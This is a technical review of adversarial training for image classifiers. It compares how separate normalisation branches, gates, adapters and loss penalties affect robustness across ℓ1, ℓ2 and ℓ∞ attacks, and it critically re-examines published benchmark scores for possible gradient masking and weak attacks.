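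Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the test attack. Xie and Yuille used targeted attacks, which have to push an image into one particular wrong class, drawn at random from 1,000. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, expose failures that targeted attacks miss. This is plausible, but their training attack also differed, with only two steps compared with Xie and Yuille's 30, and Xie and Yuille's figures show that one-branch networks do badly after training with short attacks. Testing the group-normalised network from the earlier study with untargeted attacks would show which difference matters. Until someone does that, the newer result is still the stronger evidence about pooling, because the collapse happened in networks that did not pool statistics.

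A third group removed normalisation altogether. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues used a type of ResNet that rescales the weights of each filter instead of the signals passing through it. They trained on clean and attacked ImageNet images together, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows their results for two sizes of network. They used a shortened version of AutoAttack, with two of its four attacks.

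| Network | Normalisation | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack, short version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | batch | 52.65 | 10.55 | 3.78 |
| ResNet-26 | instance | 56.78 | 11.06 | not given |
| ResNet-26 | none | 70.13 | 12.24 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50 | batch | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

Wang and colleagues also compared their ResNet-26 with a two-branch network. They blended its branches in fixed proportions because nobody can tell in advance which branch is right for a given image. When the adversarial branch made up 90% of the blend, the two-branch network was about as robust as the ResNet-26 (6.27% against 6.34% under one of AutoAttack's components), but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

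They interpret this as a solution to the problem of mixed distributions. The instance-normalisation result doesn't fit that view well, because that network doesn't pool statistics across examples either, yet it gained only half a point under PGD. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from other properties of the normaliser-free design. The gain in robustness is also uncertain. The larger normaliser-free network kept 36.11% accuracy under a PGD variant with momentum, but only 22.45% under plain PGD and 9.36% under AutoAttack. When gradient attacks with the same budget give such different results, the gradients are often a poor guide to the network's weaknesses. Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing batch normalisation in this way reduces robustness to stronger attacks.

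### Two domains or two tasks

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. On this view, hybrid training uses one set of weights for two conflicting tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. The toy model by Tramèr and Boneh shows how tasks with the same labels can require different features. A second branch would then help because it gives each task some parameters of its own.

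Networks trained for several tasks often share most of their layers but have a separate output layer for each task. Zhang and colleagues used this design for clean and attacked images, sharing every normalisation layer and pooling the statistics. At 16/255, the adversarial output layer reached 60.72% accuracy on clean images and 16.50% under AutoAttack, while the clean output layer reached 91.43% and 1.30%. Separate output layers therefore recovered about 70% of the robustness that separate branches gave, without separating the statistics. The remaining gap suggests that the conflict also affects earlier layers.

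The second test left the network with one ordinary branch and one output layer, and added a penalty for giving different answers to a clean image and its attacked copy. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where p and q are the two sets of class probabilities. It is zero only when they are identical. With this one change, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly more than two branches achieved. Clean accuracy was 68.86%, seven points above the adversarial branch. The statistics were still pooled, so pooling cannot have been an insuperable obstacle.

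TRADES, a standard method from 2019, also trains on clean images with a penalty of this type, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two-task hypothesis may explain why it works. But Xie and Yuille gained little from a similar penalty, logit pairing, which pushes the network's raw output scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image towards each other. With one branch, it raised accuracy under attack from 20.9% to 23.0%, and adding a second branch raised accuracy to 35.3%. The two penalties differ in form and perhaps in strength, and the datasets and attacks differ too, so it isn't clear why only one of them worked well.

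The two hypotheses agree that two full branches should help, but they make different predictions for most of the other experiments.

| Change to the network | Prediction if mixed statistics are the problem | Prediction if conflicting tasks are the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the statistics | robustness falls | little effect | little effect |
| Pool nothing, share all parameters | robust | not robust | one result each way |
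| Separate output layers, pooled statistics | not robust | at least partly robust | partly robust |
| Penalty on disagreement, pooled statistics | not robust | robust | robust on CIFAR-10, small gain on ImageNet |
| Separate statistics, shared γ and β | robust | little effect, or a partial gain | robust at 8/255, much less so at 16/255 |

The tasks explanation fits the results better overall, but it is also vaguer. Zhang and colleagues give no measure of how much two tasks conflict, and almost any benefit from extra parameters could count as support. The tasks explanation fits the last row only if separate statistics are treated as a crude form of separate parameters. Both explanations could also be true, since a network could suffer from conflicting tasks at every budget and from pooled statistics at some.

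In Wu and Johnson's object detector, five sets of features had different distributions but served the same task, and giving each set its own γ and β gave almost no benefit. By contrast, separate parameters make a large difference in hybrid adversarial training, which is easier to explain if the tasks differ.

For the multi-domain hypothesis, the two explanations differ most clearly on ℓ2. If the explanation based on distributions is right, images attacked under ℓ2 need their own branch because their statistics differ from the rest. If the one based on tasks is right, an ℓ2 branch helps only to the extent that resisting ℓ2 attacks requires features that resisting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks does not. The convex-hull argument and Croce and Hein's experiments both suggest that it requires few such features. A direct test would be to train networks on all three norms and compare separate statistics, a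 separate γ and β, and a merged ℓ2 branch. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network on several norms at once.

### Designs that keep the second branch

One variant of the two-branch design shows that extra parameters can change a network's scores even when they add nothing to what it can compute. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Sandwich Batch Normalization*, kept separate statistics and a separate γ and β for clean and attacked images, and inserted a shared scale and shift between them:

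$$h=\gamma_k\Big(\gamma_s\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_s\Big)+\beta_k .$$

Multiplying this out gives a layer with scale γ_kγ_s and shift γ_kβ_s + β_k, so an ordinary two-branch layer could compute the same function. Yet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the adversarial branch's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 41.60% to 43.14%. Gong and colleagues attribute such gains to better-balanced training, based on measurements in image generators.

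In that comparison, two branches beat ordinary batch normalisation by only 1.58 points, about the same as the gain from the redundant layer. The design separates both ingredients, so it doesn't show which one helps, and PGD is the attack that failed to reveal the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' one-branch network. The comparison also included mode normalisation, an older method, which scored 41.85%, level with two branches. Like Gated Batch Normalization, it blends several normalisers with learned gates, but it doesn't use labels for the kind of input.

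Researchers still use separate branches and justify them by a difference in domains. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, give clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation because of what they call an inherent domain shift. Their ResNet-18 reaches 86.83% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 52.02% under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best figures among the ten methods they compare.

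Unusually, Dong and colleagues discard the adversarial branch after training and use the clean one for every image. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a clean branch had an accuracy of 0.10% under the same attack. The most likely reason for the difference is that Dong and colleagues also penalise mismatches between the network's predictions, feature statistics and gradients on clean and attacked images, which would push the clean branch to behave like the adversarial one. TRADES, the method they build on, already reached 48.88%. They add the other parts of their method to it one at a time but don't compare one branch with two, so it is unknown how much the separate branches contribute.

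### Transformers

Image classifiers are increasingly transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Layer normalisation computes a separate mean and variance for each token, so clean and attacked images share no pooled statistics. If pooling were the only problem with hybrid training, hybrid training would work in a transformer without any changes.

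Rebuffi and colleagues trained a transformer with 86 million parameters on clean ImageNet images and on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. When the two kinds of image shared every parameter, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 0%. They then tried adapters, which are small sets of parameters that a network keeps separate for each kind of input while sharing the rest. The last two columns of the table are for the network with its adversarial adapter.

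| Parameters kept separate | Extra parameters | Clean images (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.37 | 0 |
| Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 77.68 | 50.69 |
| Position information | 151,000 | 77.75 | 49.99 |
| γ and β of all normalisation layers | 38,000 | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Classification token | 768 | 77.69 | 49.87 |

The classification token is a learned token that the network adds to the tokens of every image. Using a separate copy for each kind of image worked about as well as any of the larger adapters. With the copy for clean images, the same network correctly classified 83.56% of clean images and 0.01% of attacked ones. The final classifier in this design doesn't take the classification token as input, so the token's 768 numbers can affect the result only by influencing the other tokens.

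In these results, the network needs some way to switch between two modes of operation, and the switch can be very small. Giving the normalisation layers a separate γ and β works, but so does changing the network at its input, so the normalisation layers have no special role.

Adapters don't remove the conflict entirely. A transformer trained only on attacked images reached 56.19% accuracy under the same attack, about six points above the networks with adapters. Giving attacked images 60% of the weight in training instead of half raised the adapter approach's accuracy under attack to 52.19%. Under a stronger test that included AutoAttack, training only on attacked images scored 54.15% and the adapter approach scored 49.55%. Adapters also don't make up for a weak training attack. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced their two-step attack with either of two single-step ones, the network had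 no robustness even with its adversarial token.

Like Xie and Yuille's two-branch network, the adapted transformer has a practical problem: someone has to know which mode each image needs. Rebuffi and colleagues avoid this choice by taking a weighted average of the two tokens, which gives a single network with intermediate clean and robust accuracy. Changing the weighting moves the network smoothly between the two modes. When they instead averaged all the parameters of two separately trained transformers, both accuracies dropped at once.

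In a transformer, then, the question is which kinds of input need their own parameters, rather than which images should share statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues answered this for clean and ℓ∞-attacked images. They also trained transformers on clean and ℓ2-attacked images, mainly to improve accuracy on unusual photographs and drawings, but they never combined the two norms. Their method could also test the multi-domain hypothesis by comparing a transformer that has one token for all attacked images with one that has a separate token for each norm. Pooled statistics could not explain any difference in robustness between the two.

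## Benchmark scores of multi-branch networks and how far to trust them

The controlled experiments compared clean images with images attacked under a single norm. For networks with a branch for each norm, the main evidence is the benchmark scores that Liu and colleagues published in their 2020 preprint. These scores are very high, and how far to trust them depends largely on whether the attacks used in the tests worked properly.

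### The scores

Liu and colleagues trained a LeNet on MNIST, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The perturbation budgets were 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞ on MNIST, and 12, 0.5 and 0.03 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test used 13 attacks: two under ℓ1, four under ℓ2 and seven under ℓ∞, counting AutoAttack as one.

| Method | MNIST union (%) | MNIST clean (%) | CIFAR-10 union (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | Tiny-ImageNet union (%) | Tiny-ImageNet clean (%) |
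|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| AVG | 29.7 | 98.7 | 28.2 | 80.6 | 4.6 | 41.6 |
| MAX | 31.2 | 98.2 | 24.9 | 77.0 | 2.2 | 36.3 |
| MSD | 38.9 | 97.3 | 37.9 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 28.8 |
| Mode normalisation | 0.0 | 98.1 | 13.0 | 82.3 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| Two branches with a gate | 19.2 | 98.7 | 20.7 | 79.4 | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| Gated Batch Normalization | 68.9 | 98.7 | 48.7 | 80.7 | 38.9 | 43.4 |

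Gated Batch Normalization beats the next best method by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 19 on Tiny-ImageNet and 30 on MNIST, and its clean accuracy is at least as high as AVG's. It also leads with larger networks on CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-28-10, it reaches 51.5%, compared with 40.0% for MSD.

The comparison with AVG is the most useful one for the multi-domain hypothesis. Liu and colleagues included clean images in their AVG training, so both networks learned from the same four kinds of image, and the 20-point difference on CIFAR-10 should come from the gates and branches. The two-branch network, which is Xie and Yuille's design with a gate added, sends all three norms through one branch and does worse than AVG on CIFAR-10. Taken at face value, this result is the best evidence that the norms need to be separated from one another.

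The layer-by-layer results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. When Liu and colleagues put a gated layer at a single position in a VGG-16, clean accuracy and robustness were both lower the deeper they placed it. Gating the first layer alone gave considerable robustness, and gating more layers improved robustness further while leaving clean accuracy fairly stable. But the four sets of statistics were almost identical at the first layer, so keeping them separate could have made little difference there. The benefit of gating that layer probably comes from the gate itself or from separate values of γ and β. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that early layers matter more for robustness.

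The hard gate performed almost as well as the weighted sum. Under ℓ∞ PGD, for example, its accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 60.1%.

Multi-branch networks need more computation. Training for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 31.1 hours, compared with 20.4 for AVG and 7.7 for MSD, and classifying 10,000 images took 2.0 seconds instead of 0.6. Liu and colleagues describe the computation needed as comparable to that of other defences. This is fair for training, where generating the attacks takes most of the time, but less so for a deployed network, which runs at under a third of the speed.

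### The rival methods were weaker than in their original paper

Maini and colleagues had tested MSD and AVG on CIFAR-10 with the same three budgets, and their scores were much higher.

| Method and source | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 81.1 |
| MSD, Liu and colleagues | 38.0 | 58.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 79.1 |
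| AVG, Maini and colleagues | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 84.6 |
| AVG, Liu and colleagues | 29.2 | 59.1 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 80.6 |
| Gated Batch Normalization | 49.9 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 80.7 |

Gated Batch Normalization's lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 1.7 when measured against the original MSD score. That comparison isn't fair either, because the tests differed. Maini and colleagues ran each attack from ten random starting points on the first 1,000 test images, but they didn't use AutoAttack. In Liu and colleagues' test, their MSD network had 42.6% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD and 38.1% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack accounts for roughly half of the ten-point difference under ℓ∞.

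Training is a more likely cause of the rest than network size. A standard ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million parameters, while the PreActResNet-18 that Maini and colleagues used has 11.2 million. But MSD still reached only 40.0% on Liu and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million. Liu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, whereas *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses weight decay and 100 epochs.

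Liu and colleagues also kept the main settings the same for every method, which can favour whichever method the settings happen to suit. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the configurations they tried, and that AVG was even more sensitive. They had to adjust the ℓ1 attack separately for each method before either trained reasonably well. Their MSD network reached 58.4% on MNIST, 20 points above the figure in Liu and colleagues' table.

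Including clean images in the AVG and MAX training may also have handicapped these methods. Maini and colleagues trained both only on attacked images, and Zhang and colleagues had found that adding clean images can destroy the robustness of a one-branch network. If that happened here, some of the gain from four branches comes from separating clean images from attacked ones, as the two-domain hypothesis would predict. But the loss of robustness can't have been complete, because a one-branch ResNet-20 that Liu and colleagues trained half on clean images and half on ℓ∞ attacks kept 42.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.03% for Zhang and colleagues' network. The 40-step training attack may have helped, since Xie and Yuille also found that longer training attacks limited the damage.

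The gates are also large. Each one after the first has a hidden layer of 512 units, and a ResNet-20 has 18 gates. If each gate receives only one average value per channel, the gates have about 0.39 million parameters in total, more than the ResNet-20 itself. If they receive the full feature maps, the total is about 88 million. These parameters affect the classification only through four weights per layer, so they add less capacity than their number suggests. The gates still let the network vary its processing from image to image more than AVG and MSD networks of the same size can.

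A simple control would keep the gates and branches but divide the training images among the branches at random instead of by attack type. If that network scored as well, the benefit would have nothing to do with norms. The two-branch network is the closest to such a control, but its scores also have problems.

### Attacking the gates

Many published defences have lost most of their apparent robustness when other researchers attacked them properly. The usual cause is gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't lead an attack to errors that exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews this history, including a 2018 analysis that broke seven defences from a single conference. Masking can be unintentional, and even TRADES causes it under some training settings, according to research that Talluri summarises.

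A gated network is especially open to this problem. Each gate ends in a softmax, which turns four scores $z_0,\dots,z_3$ into the weights $g_0,\dots,g_3$. A weight responds to its own score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial z_k}=g_k(1-g_k).$$

The rate is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the weight is 0.999 or 0.001. When the gate gives one branch nearly all the weight, an ordinary gradient attack gets almost no signal that another branch would misclassify the image. It therefore searches for errors within the current branch and can miss a small change to the image that would switch branches.

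An adaptive attack can deal with this by rewarding the switch directly. One natural version is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{l}\log g^{(l)}_{j}(x+\delta)\Big],$$

where f is the whole gated network, j is the branch the attacker wants to activate, l runs over the gated layers, and λ balances the two aims. The logarithm matters because the derivative of log $g_j$ with respect to its score is 1 − $g_j$, which is close to 1 when $g_j$ is tiny. The attacker then has a usable gradient exactly where the ordinary attack has none, and can try every branch with several values of λ.

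Liu and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, but neither optimises jointly for fooling the classifier and misleading the gates. In one, they took images already attacked with PGD and perturbed them again to mislead all the gates. The ResNet-20 then classified between 71.4% and 73.2% of the images correctly, depending on the type of input, which they present as a sign of robustness. Ordinary PGD had lowered accuracy further, to 58.5% under ℓ1, 69.5% under ℓ2 and 60.1% under ℓ∞. The adaptive attack was therefore weaker than the standard one, probably because its second stage targeted only the gates and undid some of the first stage's effect.

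The test shows that an attacker can influence the gates. Accuracy at the first gate fell from 85.2% to 48.2% on ℓ1 images, and from 85% to 61% on average over the four kinds of input. At the last gate, the average fell from 66% to 49%. An attacker needs only enough wrong weights to change the final answer, even if Liu and colleagues are right that it is hard to fool every gate at once.

In the other test, they chose a branch by hand, computed the attack through it, and repeated this for all four branches. This test is better because it avoids the vanishing gradient in the gate. The lowest accuracies across the four branches were 56.4% for ℓ1, 68.2% for ℓ2 and 59.2% for ℓ∞, all within about two points of ordinary PGD. The choice of branch never changed the result by more than four points, which is surprising if the branches specialise. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the clean branch had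 almost no robustness, so one would expect attacks computed through it to look quite different from attacks on a robust branch.

Both tests also relied on PGD attacks that seem to have been weak. On the undefended ResNet-20, ℓ1 PGD left 31.7% accuracy and ℓ2 PGD left 32.1%, although other attacks with the same budgets reduced accuracy to zero. The ℓ1 attack took 50 steps of size 0.05. If that size is an ℓ1 length, the attack could move at most 2.5 from its starting point, although its budget was 12. Accuracy under these attacks is therefore little evidence that a defended network is robust.

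### Signs that attacks may be missing errors

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a standard test doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Every figure in these tables is therefore an upper limit on the true robustness. Several patterns in Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the true robustness is well below that limit.

On CIFAR-10, the gated network's accuracy was 56.0% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, and 58.1% under PGD with 1,000 small steps. PGD searches the same region far more thoroughly, so it should normally find more errors. When it finds fewer, the gradients close to the image may point in unhelpful directions. But the AVG network shows a similar reversal, with 39.9% under FGSM and 40.4% under PGD, so a gap this small isn't specific to the gates.

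A ten-step version of FGSM with momentum gives a clearer sign. It was stronger than FGSM on all ten other ResNet-20s in the comparison, but the gated one kept 72.9% accuracy against it, 17 points more than against single-step FGSM. The same reversal appears on the gated VGG-16 and WideResNet. However, lengthening PGD from 50 steps to 1,000 lowered the gated network's accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.1%, without the steady collapse that Xie and Yuille saw in their one-branch network.

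None of this directly changes the union score, because that score counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, and AutoAttack found more errors than either FGSM or PGD. The individual attacks within AutoAttack raise a different concern.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | APGD, rescaling-proof loss (%) | FAB (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack as reported (%) |
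|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| MSD | 44.3 | 39.1 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 38.1 |
| Two branches with a gate | 53.5 | 62.4 | 40.9 | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| Gated Batch Normalization | 60.8 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 60.3 | 50.9 |

If one attack finds nearly every error, adding more attacks makes little difference. This is roughly the case for MSD, which keeps 39.1% accuracy under the strongest single attack in AutoAttack and 38.1% under all four. The gated network keeps 58.9% under the strongest attack but only 50.9% under all four, so the attacks must be succeeding on different images. The strongest one missed more than a quarter of the images that AutoAttack broke. A fifth attack might well find more errors, although the four may already have found them all.

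Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is a useful check for gradient masking. Gradient attacks have more information and usually do better, as they do on MSD. On the gated network, however, Square Attack did slightly better than APGD with cross-entropy on all three datasets. This is a common symptom of masking, but it is mild here and also appears in the TRADES network.

The gated two-branch network shows far stronger signs of gradient masking. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 14.5%, while APGD left it above 50% with either loss. If these figures are right, this network masks its gradients badly. The same team built the four-branch network with a very similar design, so masking is more plausible there too, though this doesn't show that it happened.

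However, these figures may not be right. A network's accuracy against all of AutoAttack can't be higher than its accuracy against any one of the component attacks, so it should be at most 14.5% here, but the table lists 40.8%. Across the three datasets, 11 of the 26 networks have a combined accuracy higher than their accuracy against one of the components. Most of the differences are small, and random variation between runs could explain some of them, but not a 26-point difference. If the 14.5% is correct, the two-branch network's union accuracy of 20.7% is also too high.

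NATTACK is an ℓ∞ attack that needs no gradients from the network. Seven of the 11 accuracies for VGG-16 under this attack exactly match those for ResNet-20, including the 64.2% for Gated Batch Normalization. Two different architectures are very unlikely to agree so often, and the simplest explanation is that someone copied the figures from one table to the other by mistake.

The Tiny-ImageNet results are even stranger, because the gated network was more accurate under ten of the 12 attacks than on clean images. It classified 43.4% of clean images correctly, but 55.7% under ℓ1 PGD. Attacks are meant to lower accuracy, so these ten clearly did not work as intended. One possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on such images could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. A branch reserved for one kind of attack would make that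 easier. The percentages could also have different denominators, for instance if some count only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The published tables don't show which explanation is right.

The ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 has the weakest support. Liu and colleagues tested it with PGD and with the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Brendel & Bethge was the stronger attack on all ten other ResNet-20s, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, a network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 70.3% accuracy under PGD but only 22.4% under Brendel & Bethge. On the gated network, PGD was stronger, leaving 58.5% accuracy compared with 69.1% under Brendel & Bethge. The gated network's ℓ1 accuracy of 57.7% therefore depends mostly on PGD, which left the undefended network with 31.7%.

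Both ℓ1 attacks also need gradients. Maini and colleagues had included two attacks that don't, the pointwise attack and salt-and-pepper noise, and they found gradient masking in this kind of training. On MNIST, nearly all their multi-norm networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and the pointwise attack caused most of the further drop. Those networks had a single branch, so gradient masking can occur without a gate.

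Testing under ℓ1 has improved since the preprint came out, first with the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues later assembled groups of attacks that each look for the smallest successful perturbation. Their ℓ1 group matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences they held back for testing when allowed up to 12,000 passes through the network, and on eight when allowed up to 4,000.

Liu and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they would release their code on publication. If the trained weights were available, the most informative tests would be the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack and a joint attack on the classifier and its gates. If union accuracy stayed near 48.7% under both, most of these doubts would disappear.

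### Single networks since 2020

More recent methods train a single network on several norms, but they often use different budgets. *RAMP* (2024), by Jiang and Singh, adds a training loss term that brings the network's outputs under different norms closer together. *S2O* combines RAMP with a penalty that reduces the correlation between the network's weights. It describes the combination as the state of the art at both sets of budgets and reports the following results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack.

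| Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Method | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | *RAMP* | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | *RAMP* with *S2O* | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | *RAMP* | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | *RAMP* with *S2O* | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

Neither 59.9% nor 37.5% is directly comparable with the 48.7% for Gated Batch Normalization, because the attack budgets differ. The first pair of networks faced an ℓ∞ attacker with about a quarter of the budget that Liu and colleagues allowed, and the second pair faced an ℓ2 attacker with three times the budget. Under Liu and colleagues' budgets, the last network's union accuracy would be between 37.5% and about 45%. It would be at least 37.5% because every budget in the lower half of the table is at least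 as large as theirs for the same norm. It can't exceed the network's ℓ∞ accuracy, which is 43.4% at 8/255 and would be only slightly higher at their ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* is a closer match, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Its best PreActResNet-18 reaches 40.4% union accuracy, and its best WideResNet-34-10 reaches 40.6% with an optimiser that also perturbs the weights during training. A ResNet-20 from 2020, trained for 40 epochs, has a published score eight points higher, although these networks have 40 to 180 times as many parameters and were trained for 100 epochs. Their ℓ∞ budget is about 5% larger than Liu and colleagues', which might account for a point or so of the gap.

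Given the signs of weak attacks, the score is probably too high, though separate branches could instead be an excellent idea that later researchers have neglected. The ℓ∞ accuracy of 49.9% is possible in itself, since *S2O* reports 52.4% for a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ with its best recipe. But that ResNet-18 is far larger than the multi-branch network, and in Croce and Hein's tests a network trained only against ℓ∞ had almost no resistance to ℓ1.

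None of these recent methods gives each norm its own normalisation branch. The same is true of *Generalist++*, which averages the weights of separate ℓ∞ and ℓ2 learners, and of the 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, which fine-tunes one network and picks a single attack at each step based on how much that attack seems to help. Researchers now mostly change the loss, the optimiser or the order of the attacks rather than the normalisation layers.

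The rankings of these methods also depend on the budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. A comparison of one-branch and four-branch networks would be more convincing if it covered a range of budgets for each norm and used the same architecture and training throughout.

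## Generalisation to clean images and to attacks absent from training

Most images that a defended network processes will be clean, and some of the rest may carry a type of attack that it wasn't trained on. Separate normalisation branches could help with clean images, because attacked images no longer disturb the normalisation that clean ones go through. They could hurt with a new type of attack, which has no branch of its own and has to go through one fitted to something else.

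### Clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used attacked images to raise it in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, gives each batch normalisation layer a main branch for clean images and an auxiliary branch for attacked ones. At each training step, the attack computes its perturbations through the auxiliary branches, each kind of image passes through its own branches, and the sum of the two losses updates the shared weights. After training, they drop the auxiliary branches and send every image through the main ones. They need no gate because they aim for accuracy on ordinary photographs rather than resistance to attack.

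They tested the networks on ImageNet and on three harder collections. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that are difficult to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in an image while keeping the shapes. The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, with an attack budget of 4 levels out of 255.

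| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%, lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 84.5 | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Clean and attacked, one branch | 85.1 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
| Clean and attacked, two branches | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain comes from the attacked images, and the second branch adds only 0.1 points. On the harder datasets, the branch accounts for more of the improvement, about half on ImageNet-C and more than half on ImageNet-A.

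Separation also matters more in other networks. A ResNet-50 trained only on clean images reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding attacked images in the same branch lowered this to 73.5%, while giving them their own branch raised it to 77.1%. Among the EfficientNets, the benefit of the second branch on ImageNet shrank from 0.9 points in the smallest network to 0.1 in B7. These comparisons are good evidence that separation can protect accuracy on clean images, at least in networks without spare capacity.

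Xie and colleagues attribute the protection to separate statistics. To measure the mismatch between the two distributions, they sent clean images through the auxiliary branch, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 in B7. But each branch also learns its own γ and β, and Zhang and colleagues' swaps showed how much those can matter.

Rebuffi and colleagues later trained a transformer that pooled no statistics across images. Its clean accuracy was about one percentage point higher when clean and attacked images each had their own classification token than when they shared every parameter. Training on attacked images can therefore lower clean accuracy even when there are no batch statistics to distort, and a very small set of separate parameters can reduce this loss.

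AdvProp also includes an early test of more than two branches. Xie and colleagues normally train on images that an automatic procedure has rotated, sheared or otherwise altered. They suspected that these alterations also shift the distribution, so they gave the altered images an auxiliary branch and kept the main branch for unaltered ones. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points in the smallest network and not at all in the two largest. The gain may not come from the extra branch, because this version also added unaltered images to the training.

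### Leaving one norm out

The most direct evidence on attacks absent from training comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained two gated networks, each on attacks from two norms, and tested both on attacks from all three norms. Each network had three branches, one of them for clean images. The table compares these networks with other ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, all tested with the same PGD attacks. Training for every defended network also included clean images.

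| Network | Norms in training | ℓ1 PGD (%) | ℓ2 PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 58.5 | 69.5 | 80.7 |
| Gated | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 57.4 | 41.8 | 81.3 |
| Gated | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 40.9 | 65.4 | 81.1 |
| AVG, one branch | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 47.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 |
| One branch | ℓ∞ | 18.7 | 60.4 | 84.2 |
| One branch | ℓ2 | 39.8 | 62.8 | 87.9 |
| No defence | none | 31.7 | 32.1 | 89.7 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the gated networks still do better than an undefended one on the norm left out of training, and sometimes better than rivals trained on that norm. When ℓ1 is left out, the gated network scores slightly higher than MAX (40.9% against 38.1%). When ℓ2 is left out, its 41.8% is less than ten points above the undefended network and far below AVG, MAX and MSD.

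The gated network compares even less well with the plain ℓ∞-trained network. The plain network had one branch and was not trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, yet it classified 60.4% of the ℓ2-attacked images correctly. The gated network was trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and scored almost 19 percentage points lower.

These PGD attacks are weak, since the undefended network still classifies about a third of the attacked images correctly, but their weakness doesn't explain the result. Against Liu and colleagues' strongest ℓ2 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network still had 50.3% accuracy, which is higher than the gated network's accuracy against PGD alone.

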